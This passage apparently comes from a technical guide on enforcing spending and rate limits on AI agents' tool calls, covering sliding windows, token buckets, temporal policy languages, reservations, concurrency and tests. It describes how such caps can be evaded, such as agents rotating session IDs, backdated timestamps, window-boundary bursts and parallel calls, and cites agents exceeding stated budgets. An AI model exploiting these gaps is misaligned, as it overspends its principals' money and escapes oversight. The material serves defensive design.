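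At minute 61, the $100 transfer from minute 1 is exactly 60 minutes old. If the rule leaves it out, the total with t5 is $600 and the monitor allows t5. If the rule includes it, the total is $700 and the monitor denies t5. Because t5 was denied, t6 then fits under the limit a minute later.

The next table shows the trace replayed under each form of the cap. As before, the total is the sum of the completed transfers and the proposed one, and the payee check stops t3 in every case.

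| Form of the $600 cap | Transfers the cap denies | What goes through |
|---|---|---|
| whole run | t5, t6 | $500 |
| clock hour, run begins on the hour | none | $1,000 |
| clock hour, run begins at half past | t6 | $800 |
| sliding hour, without calls exactly 60 minutes old | t6 | $800 |
| sliding hour, with calls exactly 60 minutes old | t5 | $700 |
| token bucket, *b* = $600, *r* = $10 per minute | t6 | $800 |

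The token bucket is full again by minute 58. The transfer at that minute leaves $300, which grows to $330 by minute 61. The next transfer leaves $30, and by minute 62 the bucket has $40, too little for t6.

With a fixed window, the result depends on the time of day the run starts, so the same calls can pass a test in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. A sliding window depends only on the time between calls. Whether it includes a call exactly 60 minutes old matters mostly for records with coarse timestamps, like this trace. AWS reports event times in nanoseconds, so calls exactly 60 minutes apart should be very rare there.

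### The most that each form can let through

An agent can make twice as many calls as a fixed window's limit in quick succession by acting just before and just after the window resets. With a limit of two deletions per hour, it can delete two files at minute 59 and two more at minute 60. A fixed window with limit *N* can admit at most 2*N* calls in any period of one window length, because such a period overlaps at most two windows.

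A sliding window has no such boundary. Any group of admitted calls that spans less than *w* totals at most *N*, because all of them were in the window when the monitor decided the last one. Over a longer time *T*, the agent can use the full limit once at the start and again each time *w* has passed, for a maximum of *N*(⌊*T*/*w*⌋ + 1).

A token bucket with capacity *b* and refill rate *r* admits calls worth at most *b* + *rw* tokens in any period of length *w*. It holds at most *b* tokens when the period starts, at most *rw* more arrive during it, and each admitted call must spend tokens already in the bucket. An agent reaches this maximum if it empties a full bucket at the start of the period and then spends each token as it arrives.

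The bucket in the table can therefore admit $600 + 60 × $10 = $1,200 in an hour, twice the limit its settings seem to set. An author could hold every hour to $600 with a $300 bucket that refills at $5 per minute. On the trace, this stricter bucket would deny both t5 and t6. It also blocks any single transfer above $300 and halves the long-run amount the agent can send per hour.

The bucket is most useful when the acceptable burst differs from the acceptable long-run rate. An agent that reads 20 files at the start of each task and then works on them for an hour could have a bucket of 20 reads that refills at one every three minutes. A limit of one read every three minutes would slow it down needlessly.

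### Loops and irreversible losses

Time windows suit harms that come from speed. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that retries a failing tool all night and uses up its language model budget. A whole-run total is a poor defense against this, because if it is high enough for a week of ordinary work, a loop can use it all up in minutes.

How well a sliding window stops a loop depends on whether it counts denied attempts. Suppose the limit is three calls in five minutes and the agent retries every minute. If denied attempts count, the window soon holds more than three attempts, and the monitor blocks every retry until the agent slows down. If only permitted calls count, the monitor allows three calls every five minutes for as long as the loop runs. Counting denied attempts works better against loops, but it can keep a legitimate agent locked out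 if it retries after each denial.

How fast an agent acts matters less when it can't undo its actions. The same AWS announcement mentions an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, with nothing tracking the total. The company would owe the same amount if the agent spread the orders over a month. Losses from payments or deletions add up over the whole run, so only a limit on the run's total can cap them.

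An agent can stay within an hourly limit indefinitely while its total keeps growing. With a limit of $600 per hour, it can send $14,400 a day, or more than $5 million a year. One of AWS's sample policies blocks a transfer that would bring the total for five minutes to 3,000, but an agent that sends 2,999 every five minutes can still move 863,712 a day. An agent could do this without being malicious, because a monitor can return the reason for a denial, and an agent told that it has reached an hourly cap may wait and then continue.

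A whole-run total lets the agent use the full amount in the first minute. A breach also doesn't clear with time, so a long-running agent eventually stops until someone raises the cap. If a new session resets the total, the cap doesn't limit use across sessions.

Using both limits covers more cases than using either alone. With caps of $600 per hour and $5,000 per run, an attacker who takes control of the agent can take at most $600 in the first hour and needs eight hours to take the full $5,000. The hourly cap gives people time to react, and an author can set it based on their reaction time. If a team takes three and a half hours to notice a problem and stop the agent, the formula for sliding windows gives a maximum loss of 4 × $600 = $2,400. The whole-run cap limits the loss if nobody notices.

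AWS released a policy language for sessions and, separately, rate limits for its gateway, the service that an agent's calls pass through. The gateway limits three quantities for each user, per second or per minute, and a limit on only one would miss activity that shows up in the others. AWS explains that a retry loop produces many requests, a task with a lot of reasoning uses the model heavily, and a long research session keeps a connection open with little traffic.

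In AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, an administrator chooses which fields separate the totals, much like a grouping key, and a call must pass every limit that applies to it. AWS calls the resulting groups of traffic "buckets", but they are not token buckets. If the rate-limit service is unavailable, the gateway lets calls through by default, and AWS warns against relying on these limits alone for security. That default is reasonable for controlling load but wrong for a cap on payments, because an outage would remove the cap.

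### A sliding count in Datalog

Datalog has no special notation for time, but a rule can compare timestamps like any other numbers. This Soufflé program allows two deletions in any hour:

```
recent(d) :- proposed(c), request(c, _, now),
             request(d, "delete", t), now - t < 60.

deny(c) :- proposed(c), request(c, "delete", _),
           n = count : { recent(_) }, n > 2.
```

The first rule takes the time of the proposed call as `now` and collects every deletion less than 60 minutes old, including the proposed one. At minute 63, the deletion from minute 2 is 61 minutes old, so the count is 2 and the rule allows d3. A whole-run limit of two would block it. If the agent had proposed d3 at minute 61, the first deletion would have been 59 minutes old, and the rule would have denied the call.

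In a Datalog without aggregates, an author can add the same age condition, `now - t < 60`, to the rule that lists three different deletions. Changing the condition to `now / 60 = t / 60` gives a fixed window, provided that times are in minutes counted from a full hour and the division drops the remainder. Without a condition on `t`, the limit applies to the whole-run total. A token bucket is harder to write because its level depends on earlier decisions. The rules would have to carry the level from call to call, or the host program could keep it and supply it as a fact.

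*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the FORGE paper, notes that Datalog has no built-in notion of time and suggests adding operators in the style of MFOTL. Policy writers could then state a rate limit directly instead of tracking timestamps by hand.

Rules with a time window are easy to get wrong because each one has to find the current time, subtract in the right direction and use the same unit as the record. If the monitor stores seconds instead of minutes, the program above still compiles, but its window shrinks from an hour to a minute.

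FORGE's record of dependencies can be used to trace a secret into an email, but it leaves some events in parallel work unordered and doesn't show how many minutes passed between two deletions. The monitor has to supply timestamps from synchronized clocks to measure that time.

A window also makes conclusions expire. In the trace, `recent("d1")` holds for a call at minute 61 but not at minute 62, although nothing has been removed from the record. An engine that evaluates each call from scratch handles this without difficulty, but one that keeps its conclusions between calls has to withdraw those that have expired. FORGE presents this kind of reuse as a goal because a session's event graph only grows, but facts about a time window can stop being true as time passes.

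### The same window in MFOTL

MFOTL puts the time limit into the operator. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, extended the logic with aggregates such as count, sum, minimum, maximum and average. One of their examples limits each user's credit card withdrawals to $10,000 in 31 days. With words in place of the logical symbols, it reads:

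```
ALWAYS FORALL u. FORALL s.
  [SUM_a a. ONCE[0,31) withdraw(u, a)](s; u)
  IMPLIES s <= 10000
```

`withdraw(u, a)` is true at a time point where user `u` withdraws amount `a`. With `ONCE[0,31)` in front, it is also true at later time points less than 31 days after the withdrawal. The square bracket includes 0 and the round bracket excludes 31.

`SUM_a` adds up the values of `a`. The second `a`, before the dot, marks a variable used only inside the sum, so it doesn't appear in the result. In `(s; u)`, `s` is the total and `u` is the grouping key, so each user gets a separate total. The last line requires that total to be at most $10,000, and `ALWAYS` applies the requirement at every time point.

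The $600 hourly cap has the same form but needs no grouping:

```
ALWAYS FORALL s.
  [SUM_a a, i. ONCE[0,60) (transfer(a) AND tp(i))](s)
  IMPLIES s <= 600
```

Here `transfer(a)` stands for a transfer the rule should count. As in MonPoly's example, `tp(i)` records each transfer's time point, which keeps equal amounts separate. `tp(i)` must be inside the parentheses that follow `ONCE`. If it were outside them, every transfer would get the current time point, and t4 and t5 would merge because both are $300. The total at minute 62 would then be $500 instead of $800, and the breach would go undetected.

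Basin and colleagues use sets, which don't keep duplicates, because a withdrawal that satisfies both sides of an "or" could otherwise count once or twice, and either choice can break standard laws of logic. Negation causes even more problems. To count matching events separately, the rule writer can add whatever distinguishes them.

When there is a grouping key, empty sets are handled much as in Nemo. A user with no withdrawals gets no total, so an "at least" requirement again needs a separate case for empty groups. Without a key, the count and sum of an empty set are 0.

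Changing the window takes only a small edit to the interval. `[0,60]` includes a transfer exactly 60 minutes old and gives $700 at minute 61. `[60,120)` covers the hour before the most recent one. Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider explain in *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* that an operator with no interval has no time limit, so `ONCE` by itself gives a whole-run total.

`ONCE` is a special case of a more general operator, `SINCE`. The formula `p SINCE[0,60) q` is true if *q* held at some time point less than 60 minutes ago and *p* has held at every time point after it, up to now. If *p* is always true, only the condition on *q* remains, and that is `ONCE`. The general form is useful for retry loops, because a rule can count the failures that no success has followed:

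```
[CNT_i i. (NOT ok SINCE[0,600] (fail AND tp(i)))](n)
```

If times are in seconds, `n` is the number of failed calls in the last ten minutes that no successful call has followed. A monitor could stop the agent when `n` reaches three.

The same limit needs a very long formula without aggregates. In *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues write a similar rule for a robot that must not move after three failed transmissions in ten minutes. The formula nests one failure inside another, using six operators that each have their own time limit. To cover the ten minutes exactly, it needs 664,353,676,371 alternatives, one for each way of dividing 600 seconds among the six operators. They solve this by adding regular expressions with a single time limit for the whole pattern. A count also works when only the number of failures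 matters, as it does here.

### Dogwood's operators

Dogwood makes a subset of MFOTL available inside Cedar's permit and forbid rules. With the tool's name shortened, a limit of two deletions per hour looks like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == delete, resource)
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint).
       where (formerly within 1h
         (delete::request{ eventResource: resource }
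          && tp(t))))
    == n && n > 2
};
```

The first line is ordinary Cedar and selects the calls the rule applies to. `when temporal` introduces the condition on the session's history. `formerly within 1h` corresponds to `ONCE`, and `count for (t: Timepoint)` counts the time points at which a deletion request occurred. `exists (n: Long)` names the result `n` so that the rule can compare it with 2. The comparison is the reverse of the one in the MFOTL formulas above, because those state what must always hold, whereas a forbid rule describes the violation.

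AWS requires every such pattern to include the field `eventResource: resource`, which restricts the match to events on the same resource as the current call. The $900 cap shown earlier has the same form but uses `sum`.

The shorter operators are `formerly`, `count_within`, `count_distinct_within` and `sum_within`. InfoQ also describes a `bind` operator, which names an aggregate so that it can be compared with the current request. Dogwood also has `since within`, which works like `SINCE`. One of AWS's samples uses it to make an approval valid for a single transfer, by requiring that no transfer has completed since the last approval.

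A cool-down is a sliding window that allows one action. AWS's example forbids a transfer if another completed within the last minute. The rule has to look for response events, because a pattern for requests would match the request the monitor is deciding on, and the tool would never run. In the count above, by contrast, including the current request is useful. An author could also write the cool-down as a count of requests greater than one, but failed attempts might then extend the wait.

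To evaluate a rule, Dogwood turns the temporal condition into a field in Cedar's context, the set of facts Cedar uses about a request. The interpreter fills in the field from the event history, and Cedar then makes the decision. According to InfoQ, Cedar's automated reasoning tools can't analyze temporal conditions. AWS says this is why it created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A team with a $600 cap in Dogwood therefore has to rely more on tests to find conflicts between its rules.

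### Dogwood's quotas and missing calendar windows

AWS's hosted version of Dogwood limits how much history a rule can use. AWS lists these quotas:

| Quota | Value |
|---|---|
| longest time window in a condition | 24 hours |
| temporal operators in one policy | 3 |
| temporal policies in one policy engine | 25 |

The quota on operators makes it awkward to put several limits in one policy, since `sum` and `formerly within` are both temporal operators. Separate forbid rules are simpler, because any one of them can block a call. But with an hourly and a daily cap for each tool, 12 tools use 24 of the 25 allowed policies.

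The 24-hour maximum matters more because the service deletes events older than that, so it can't compute a whole-run total for a session that lasts longer than a day. In the private-banking example, AWS implements the $60,000 session cap as a sum over 24 hours. According to the walkthrough, trades stop at the cap until a new session begins. But in a week-long session, each trade drops out of the sum after a day and the agent can trade again, so it could make almost $420,000 in trades.

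An author can keep the cap accurate by ending every session within 24 hours, but each new session starts from zero. A run that lasts longer needs a counter outside Dogwood to keep the total.

Dogwood has no calendar windows yet either, but InfoQ lists windows tied to the clock among AWS's plans for the language. For now, a sliding 24-hour window can enforce a daily limit, though it may also block spending that a daily limit would allow. If no 24-hour period exceeds $600, no calendar day does, except possibly the 25-hour day when clocks go back.

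A rolling 24-hour limit is stricter than a calendar-day limit and can surprise users. An agent that spends its full $600 at 5 p.m. on Monday can't pay an invoice at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, even though a calendar-day limit would have reset at midnight.

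## Enforcing a limit when calls overlap and costs are unknown

In the replays of the $600 cap, each transfer finished before the agent proposed the next, and the monitor had its amount in advance. In practice, an agent often sends several calls at once, and some tools report what a call cost only after it has run. A cap that works in the replays can then let too much through.

### One decision, step by step

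A monitor that enforces a numeric limit can handle each call in this order:

1. It records a request event with the call's time and arguments.
2. It computes the total, with or without the event it has just recorded.
3. It compares the total with the limit.
4. It allows or denies the call.
5. If it allowed the call, the tool runs.
6. It records the outcome as a response or an error event.

Steps 2 and 3 have to match. With a limit of two deletions, this is how many get through:

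| What the count covers | Deny if the count is more than 2 | Deny if the count is 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| earlier deletions and the proposed one | 2 | 1 |
| earlier deletions only | 3 | 2 |

In AWS's service, the count includes the current request only if the rule counts the same action that the monitor is deciding on. Copying a comparison from one rule to another can therefore shift the limit by one. Suppose that after two deletions, one rule blocks further deletions and another blocks emails. The deletion rule needs "more than 2" because the count includes the proposed deletion, but the email rule needs "2 or more" because an email doesn't add to the count.

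The same mistake in a cool-down rule blocks the action for ever. Suppose a rule forbids a transfer if the record contains a transfer request from the last minute. When the agent proposes its first transfer, the monitor records the request and then checks the rule. It finds the request it has just recorded, which is zero seconds old, and denies the call. Waiting an hour doesn't help, because the next request will also be zero seconds old when the monitor checks it.

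AWS's sample cool-down avoids this by matching response events, which works when the agent makes one call at a time. If the agent proposes three transfers at once, none of them has a response yet, so all three pass the cool-down. A rule that denies a transfer when the last minute contains more than one request would stop the second and third.

### Three transfers at once

Spending caps have the same weakness. In AWS's example, which InfoQ retells, an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers before any has finished. The table compares a rule that sums response events with one that sums request events. Both rules deny a transfer if the total is more than $5,000.

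| Decision | Sum of responses | Verdict | Sum of requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first transfer | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| second transfer | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| third transfer | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The rule that sums responses allows $6,000 in transfers. Adding the proposed amount to the completed transfers works well for an agent that makes one call at a time, but it doesn't fix the problem when calls overlap, because each decision would compare only its own $2,000 with the cap. With 50 simultaneous transfers, the agent could send $100,000.

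The missing amounts belong to calls that the monitor has allowed but that are still running. A sum of requests includes these amounts, and so does the total of permitted calls computed from stored verdicts.

A limit on outcomes can be exceeded even when calls arrive one at a time. In an example from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, a rule counts only requests that the site answers with error code 400 and allows at most one. The code is unknown until the site answers, so the rule lets a second such request through, and the counter reaches 2 before blocking starts. A limit on errors can't avoid this, but a cap on transfers can, because the amount is in the request.

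### Why decisions have to take turns

Summing requests isn't enough if the decisions overlap. Suppose three copies of the monitor share one record, and each handles one of the $2,000 transfers. If all three read the record while it is still empty, each adds its own $2,000 and allows the transfer. If all three write to the record before any of them reads it, each reads a total of $6,000 and denies its transfer, although two of the transfers would have fit within the limit. To avoid both errors, each copy has to check the total and record its request in a single step that no other copy can interrupt.

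A database can do this with a conditional update:

```
UPDATE budget SET used = used + 2000
WHERE id = 'payments' AND used + 2000 <= 5000;
```

The update changes the row only if the transfer fits within the limit, and the monitor allows the call only if the row changed. The database must run updates to the same row one after another and check the condition each time.

Unkey, which provides rate limiting for software interfaces, uses compare-and-swap to update its counters. For each request, it reads the counter, decides whether to allow the request, and saves the new count only if the counter still has the value it read. If another request has changed the counter, it starts again. This protects a counter that one process keeps in its own memory, but several processes with separate counters could still exceed a limit together.

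According to AWS, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service that hosts Dogwood, allows no more than one authorization request at a time in each session. An author should test whether a second request waits or fails, since an agent might retry after a failure. Handling requests one at a time wouldn't fix the rule that sums responses, because the monitor can still make all three decisions before the first transfer finishes. A cap needs decisions that don't overlap and a total that includes calls still running.

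Because of this restriction, AWS recommends keeping each session as narrow as possible. That advice conflicts with spending caps, because splitting one job into ten sessions lets ten decisions run at the same time but also gives the job ten separate budgets.

Some products let an administrator choose speed over accuracy. Zuplo's *Complex Rate Limiting Policy* describes an asynchronous mode that checks the limit without delaying the request, and warns that some requests over the limit may get through. A few extra requests might matter if they make payments, though they rarely do if they only load pages.

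### Setting aside an amount before the call runs

A request doesn't always contain the cost of the call. For example, an agent may pay for computing time by the second, or for a search by the number of results. In such cases, the monitor can make a reservation, which sets aside an upper bound on the cost from the budget before the call runs.

Let *B* be the budget, *S* the total of costs already settled, and *R* the total of open reservations. A call with upper bound *u* may run if *S* + *R* + *u* ≤ *B*. The two totals then change as follows:

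| Event | Change |
|---|---|
| the monitor allows the call | *R* rises by *u* |
| the call finishes and costs *c* | *R* falls by *u*, and *S* rises by *c* |
| the call certainly failed without a charge | *R* falls by *u* |
| no answer arrives | none |

If no call costs more than its upper bound *u*, *S* + *R* never exceeds *B*, regardless of how calls overlap or the order in which they finish. The monitor adds a reservation only if the sum will stay within *B*, and settling a call changes the sum by *c* − *u*, which is zero or less.

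Take a budget of $10 and calls that can each cost up to $4:

| Step | Event | Settled | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the monitor allows call A | $0 | $4 | $6 |
| 2 | the monitor allows call B | $0 | $8 | $2 |
| 3 | the monitor denies call C, which needs $4 | $0 | $8 | $2 |
| 4 | A finishes and costs $1.50 | $1.50 | $4 | $4.50 |
| 5 | the agent proposes C again as call D, and the monitor allows it | $1.50 | $8 | $0.50 |
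| 6 | B fails, and the provider confirms that it charged nothing | $1.50 | $4 | $4.50 |
| 7 | D times out | $1.50 | $4 | $4.50 |
| 8 | the monitor allows call E | $1.50 | $8 | $0.50 |
| 9 | the bill for D arrives, for $3 | $4.50 | $4 | $1.50 |
| 10 | E finishes and costs $2.50 | $7 | $0 | $3 |

Mistakes are likely at the timeout in step 7. A timeout means only that no answer came in time, and the provider may still have done the work. If the monitor had released the $4 held for D, it would have had room for two more calls instead of one. If both of those calls had cost $4, the bill for D would have brought the total to $12.50.

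The same accounting takes a few lines of Soufflé, with amounts in cents:

```
charge(c, x) :- settled(c, x).
charge(c, u) :- reserved(c, u), !settled(c, _), !released(c).
charge(c, u) :- proposed(c), bound(c, u).

deny(c) :- proposed(c),
           total = sum x : { charge(_, x) },
           total > 1000.
```

The monitor records the `settled`, `reserved` and `released` facts, so the program is stratified. If a bill arrives after the monitor has released the call's reservation, the first rule still counts the bill. The upper bound has to come from the monitor or the tool's price list, because an agent could set its own bound to one cent.

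A sum of requests works like a reservation that the monitor never corrects. AWS's sample budget adds up the values of an input field, so if a call fails or costs less than expected, its full amount still counts toward the total until the call leaves the time window.

### Retries after a lost answer

An agent will often retry a call after a timeout. If the provider accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognize a repeated request, the retry can reuse the original key and reservation because the provider carries out the request at most once. Without a key, the retry is a new call that needs its own reservation, and the customer may receive two refunds.

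*Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions, handles unknown outcomes cautiously. Its running example is a support workflow that refunds $73. If the confirmation gets lost, the system should look up whether the refund happened rather than treat the missing answer as permission to refund again. If the provider offers no reliable way to recognize duplicates or report the outcome, Matoi records the outcome as unknown, keeps the reservation and doesn't resend. It does the same after a restart.

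This protects the budget but can stop the agent. With the $10 budget above, two unanswered calls would hold $8 until someone found out what they cost. A deployment needs a routine for resolving such calls, such as comparing open reservations with the provider's bill every night. Releasing the reservations automatically after an hour would be simpler, but spending could then exceed the cap if the provider had charged for the calls.

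### When only the bill shows the cost

The upper bound for a payment is its amount, but the monitor has to calculate the bound for a call to a language model. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Suppose input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25. A request with 20,000 input tokens and a maximum of 4,000 output tokens costs at most $0.10 + $0.10 = $0.20. If the output is only 800 tokens, the bill is $0.12, and the monitor returns $0.08 to the budget.

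In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) built a reservation system of this kind and measured how much it set aside. The default version estimates the input from its length in bytes. It doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models because the actual input was up to 1.88 times the unadjusted estimate when a request contained nested tool descriptions. Across 5,190 calls, reservations averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times.

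Such large overestimates restrict parallel work. If a call that costs $0.50 needs a $3 reservation, a $10 budget allows only three such calls at once, although it could pay for twenty. Overestimates also tie up money in prepaid accounts. Khan calculates that a service with 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would reserve $3,000 a day to spend $500. An estimator that adapts to past calls lowered the median estimate to 2.1 times the actual cost. Calling the provider's own tokenizer brought the estimate close to the actual cost, but added an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

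The method fails for reasoning models, which produce hidden text before they answer. Khan notes that providers bill for this text but that the maximum output setting doesn't limit it. A call can therefore cost more than its reservation, and *S* + *R* can exceed the budget. For these models, Khan treats reservations as a backup and relies mainly on the provider's controls on reasoning.

A limit on calls is easier to enforce exactly than a limit on tokens. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give an agent a contract with separate budgets for tokens, calls, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and money, as well as a maximum duration. The contract ends when any of these runs out. A monitor can hold calls to exactly 50 because each new call adds one to the count. Token use, as Ye and Tan point out, is observable only after the fact. If an agent has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens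 and the next call uses 8,000, the total reaches 107,000 before the contract can end.

Their definitions also conflict when a total is exactly at the limit. An agent satisfies its constraints if it uses no more than its budget, but the contract counts as violated once use reaches the budget. With a budget of 50 calls, an agent that makes exactly 50 complies under the first definition and violates the contract under the second, so an implementer has to choose between them.

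Even a rough cap is worth having. Ye and Tan describe two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. At that average rate, about $178 an hour, a cap of $1,000 would have stopped them within about six hours, even if the last call had gone somewhat over the cap. Telling the agents about a budget would have been less reliable. In earlier work that Ye and Tan cite, models often exceeded a tight budget stated in their prompt.

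Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, calculate the largest possible number of attempts before a run starts. Their runs consist of steps, each with a maximum number of attempts and an independent check that decides whether it succeeded. A failure in a later step can also send work back to an earlier one, which they call a repair. If step *v* may make *m*ᵥ attempts and the whole run may make *R* repairs, the number of attempts is at most

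(*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ.

A run with three steps, three attempts per step and two repairs can make at most 3 × 9 = 27 attempts, because the first pass and each repair allow up to nine. The repair limit has to cover the whole run. A repair restores the attempts of the steps it reruns, so if each step had its own repair limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

A limit on attempts limits spending only if each attempt has a maximum cost. With a firm maximum of $2 per attempt, the run above could cost at most $54. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore enforce their spending ceiling during attempts as well as between them. They also keep part of it in reserve so that an agent that hits the ceiling can still write a handover. A model call already under way can still cost more than expected. The reserve can cover this only if it is larger than the possible excess, and whatever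 the call uses is no longer available for the handover.

They also checked their own work and found that it declared six bounds in a readable place but never enforced them. Microsoft's sample limit on tool calls can also go unenforced, because it depends on a loop that the application may not contain.

### Sessions that restart the count

A caller who can start new sessions at will can get around a per-session cap. In AgentCore, the caller supplies the session ID, and a new ID starts with an empty history, so a caller who uses ten IDs can spend $6,000 under a cap of $600 per session. AWS therefore describes its rate limits as a way to shape cooperative behavior, not as a hard limit on a caller who controls the ID.

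A session begins with the first request that carries its ID and expires 24 hours after the last one. AWS provides no way to close it earlier, so an agent that could choose its own ID could rotate among several open sessions. The application should create the ID outside the agent's control and keep using it for as long as the budget is meant to last.

According to AWS's documentation, a request without an ID fails if the policy engine contains a temporal policy, but in the banking walkthrough the service generates an ID. If the service generated a new ID for each such call, every call would have an empty history and a cap on the total would never apply. Sending two calls without an ID would show what the service does.

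Changing a policy can also reset a budget. When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the active sessions, and the agent must start a new one with no history. If the cap falls from $600 to $400 just after minute 58 of the trace, as in the example with stored verdicts, the new session allows the $300 transfer at minute 61, and the real total reaches $800. Until AWS can carry totals over to new sessions, the administrator should subtract what the agent has already spent from the new cap or block further transfers until the job ends.

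### Several agents, one budget

Agents that work on the same job may need to share a budget. Commonly, either the parent agent divides the money in advance or all the agents draw on one ledger.

Ye and Tan divide a parent agent's budget among its sub-agents, and require that the parts never add up to more than the parent has. A parent with $60 could give three sub-agents $20 each. They can then work without checking each other's totals, but one that needs $30 has to stop even if the other two need only $5 each. A shared ledger would let all three finish for $40, but decisions would have to go through it one at a time.

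Matoi uses a shared ledger to limit the total of all refunds, separately from the limit on each one. In Wang's example, current policy allows refunds of up to $80, so the $73 refund passes on its own. If the ledger's limit were $200, a third $73 refund would fail because it would bring the total to $219. Matoi can reuse an earlier analysis of what an action will do, but it checks the ledger again every time because another agent may have spent the money since. If a refund runs in the same database as the ledger, one transaction can cover both. If the refund goes through an outside provider, the system can only take its turn to reserve the amount in the ledger and then wait for the result.

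In AgentCore, agents can share a session's history. When one agent calls another through AWS's gateways, the service passes a token with the session ID and the caller's identity, so both agents' calls can count toward the same cap. This works only within one AWS account and region, and any other component between the agents has to forward the token.

A budget for language model costs can cover a person or a team instead of a session. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026), a press release in Chinese, announces a gateway that applies dollar budgets for each user and user group before a request reaches the model.

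*Trident* (2026) shows how a single monitor can keep the state for a system with several models. One model plans the tool calls, another reads untrusted text, and a third writes the policy. The monitor checks the output of all three and keeps a record of earlier calls, so it can catch several payments that are each within a cap but exceed it together. In the paper's example, the policy permits one payment of at most $5,000 to a vendor on file. Limiting both the number and the size of payments limits the total without adding up the amounts. If the policy permitted three such payments, the total could reach $15,000.

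Trident also has two budgets, measured in bits of information instead of money, that limit how far untrusted text can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among four options uses two, whatever the answer is. Like a reservation, this deduction covers the worst case, but it can't be corrected later. With budgets of three bits and two bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2⁵ = 32 observable traces, if the trusted inputs and the models' randomness stay the same.

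### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan's June 2026 paper also uses public GitHub issues from 2023 to 2026 to catalogue 63 confirmed budget overruns across 21 agent frameworks. Each entry quotes an issue and a statement from a user or maintainer, and gives the dollar loss if someone reported it. Another 47 entries describe missing safeguards without a confirmed overrun: 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

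Two people independently sorted 113 entries into four classes, such as confirmed incident or feature request, and agreed on 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84. They agreed much less on the catalogue's eight groups of causes, where kappa was 0.44, and Khan calls that grouping exploratory. The catalogue is good evidence that overruns recur in independently developed frameworks, but it can't show how common they are, because it selects cases where something went wrong and leaves out closed platforms.

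One cause in the catalogue is a race between parallel decisions. In 11 incidents, a parent agent gave work to several sub-agents at once, and they spent from the same budget without coordinating. Khan reproduced this in Python, and sub-agents that checked the budget concurrently without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. Three more careful versions, including one that used a counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 runs each.

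Khan's version is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to a sub-agent. This prevents a programmer from forgetting the lock, but it doesn't make the cap tighter. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. A team that writes in Python therefore has little reason to switch to Rust just to enforce a budget. It does need a test that starts several sub-agents at once, because a missing lock doesn't show up when calls arrive one by one.

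### What the log has to guarantee

Every total in this section comes from a log, so the cap is no more reliable than the events in that log. Trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage each protect the total from a different failure, and all three are among the requirements that InfoQ reports from Dogwood's code repository.

The monitor should timestamp each event itself. If the agent's machine supplied the timestamps, the agent could backdate a $600 transfer by an hour, which would immediately remove it from a sliding one-hour total. A clock that accidentally jumps forward an hour has the same effect. Machines that share a budget also need synchronized clocks.

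A forged message that a call failed would release the call's reservation even though the money had already been spent. A forged request could use up the budget and block legitimate work. The monitor should accept an outcome only from the tool that ran the call, and match it to the call's ID. Even an authentic report can be wrong. Khan's cap depends on providers reporting usage truthfully, and a model call that the agent cancels halfway may end without a usage report. In that case, the monitor should keep the reservation rather than record a cost of zero.

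The monitor has to save the reservation to durable storage before the tool runs. Then, if it crashes during a transfer, it restarts with an open reservation and can check with the provider whether the transfer went through. If it ran the transfer first and crashed before saving, it would have no record of the money it had sent.

According to the repository, teams should also use consistent field and action names, log decisions and keep customers strictly separate. Renaming the amount field could make a sum miss new transfers, and mixing customers' histories could let one customer's spending block another's. Because the log may hold sensitive data, teams should also have a policy on how long to keep it, according to the repository. Deleting old events would lower a whole-run total, so a team that has to delete them should first save their sum and add it to every later total.

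## Testing a counting rule and measuring its running cost

A rule that adds up the wrong events can give wrong verdicts even when the log is complete. Most rules with this mistake still compile and give the right verdicts on an ordinary run, so the rule's author has to write test runs that expose it.

### Test runs with expected verdicts

The tests below cover two limits. The first allows two file deletions per run, and each file counts separately even if one call deletes several. The second caps transfers at $600 in any 60 minutes. Its total includes the proposed transfer and every transfer the monitor has already allowed, except those 60 or more minutes old. Refunds don't reduce the total. Each row is a separate run that starts at half past the hour, with calls a minute apart unless the row gives a different interval.

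| Test | Calls | Expected verdicts | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N and N + 1 calls | delete x, y, then z | allow, allow, deny | a limit that is off by one |
| same file again | delete x, y, then x | allow, allow, deny | counting files instead of deletions |
| equal amounts | $250, $250, $250 | allow, allow, deny | merging equal transfers |
| empty history | $700 | deny | a total with no value before the first transfer |
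| window's edge | $600 at minute 0, $100 at minute 59, $100 at minute 60 | allow, deny, allow | wrong boundary, wrong time unit or a clock-hour window |
| denied call | $250 to an unknown payee, then $500 | deny, allow | counting denied transfers |
| retry with the same idempotency key | $400 (times out), the same call again, then $200 | allow, allow, allow | counting one payment twice |
| retry without a key | $400 (times out), then $400 | allow, deny | treating a timeout as a failure |
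| refund | $500, a refund of $300, then $200 | allow the first transfer, deny the second | subtracting refunds |
| parallel calls | $250, $260 and $270 at once | allow two, deny one | leaving out calls still running, or deciding calls at the same time |
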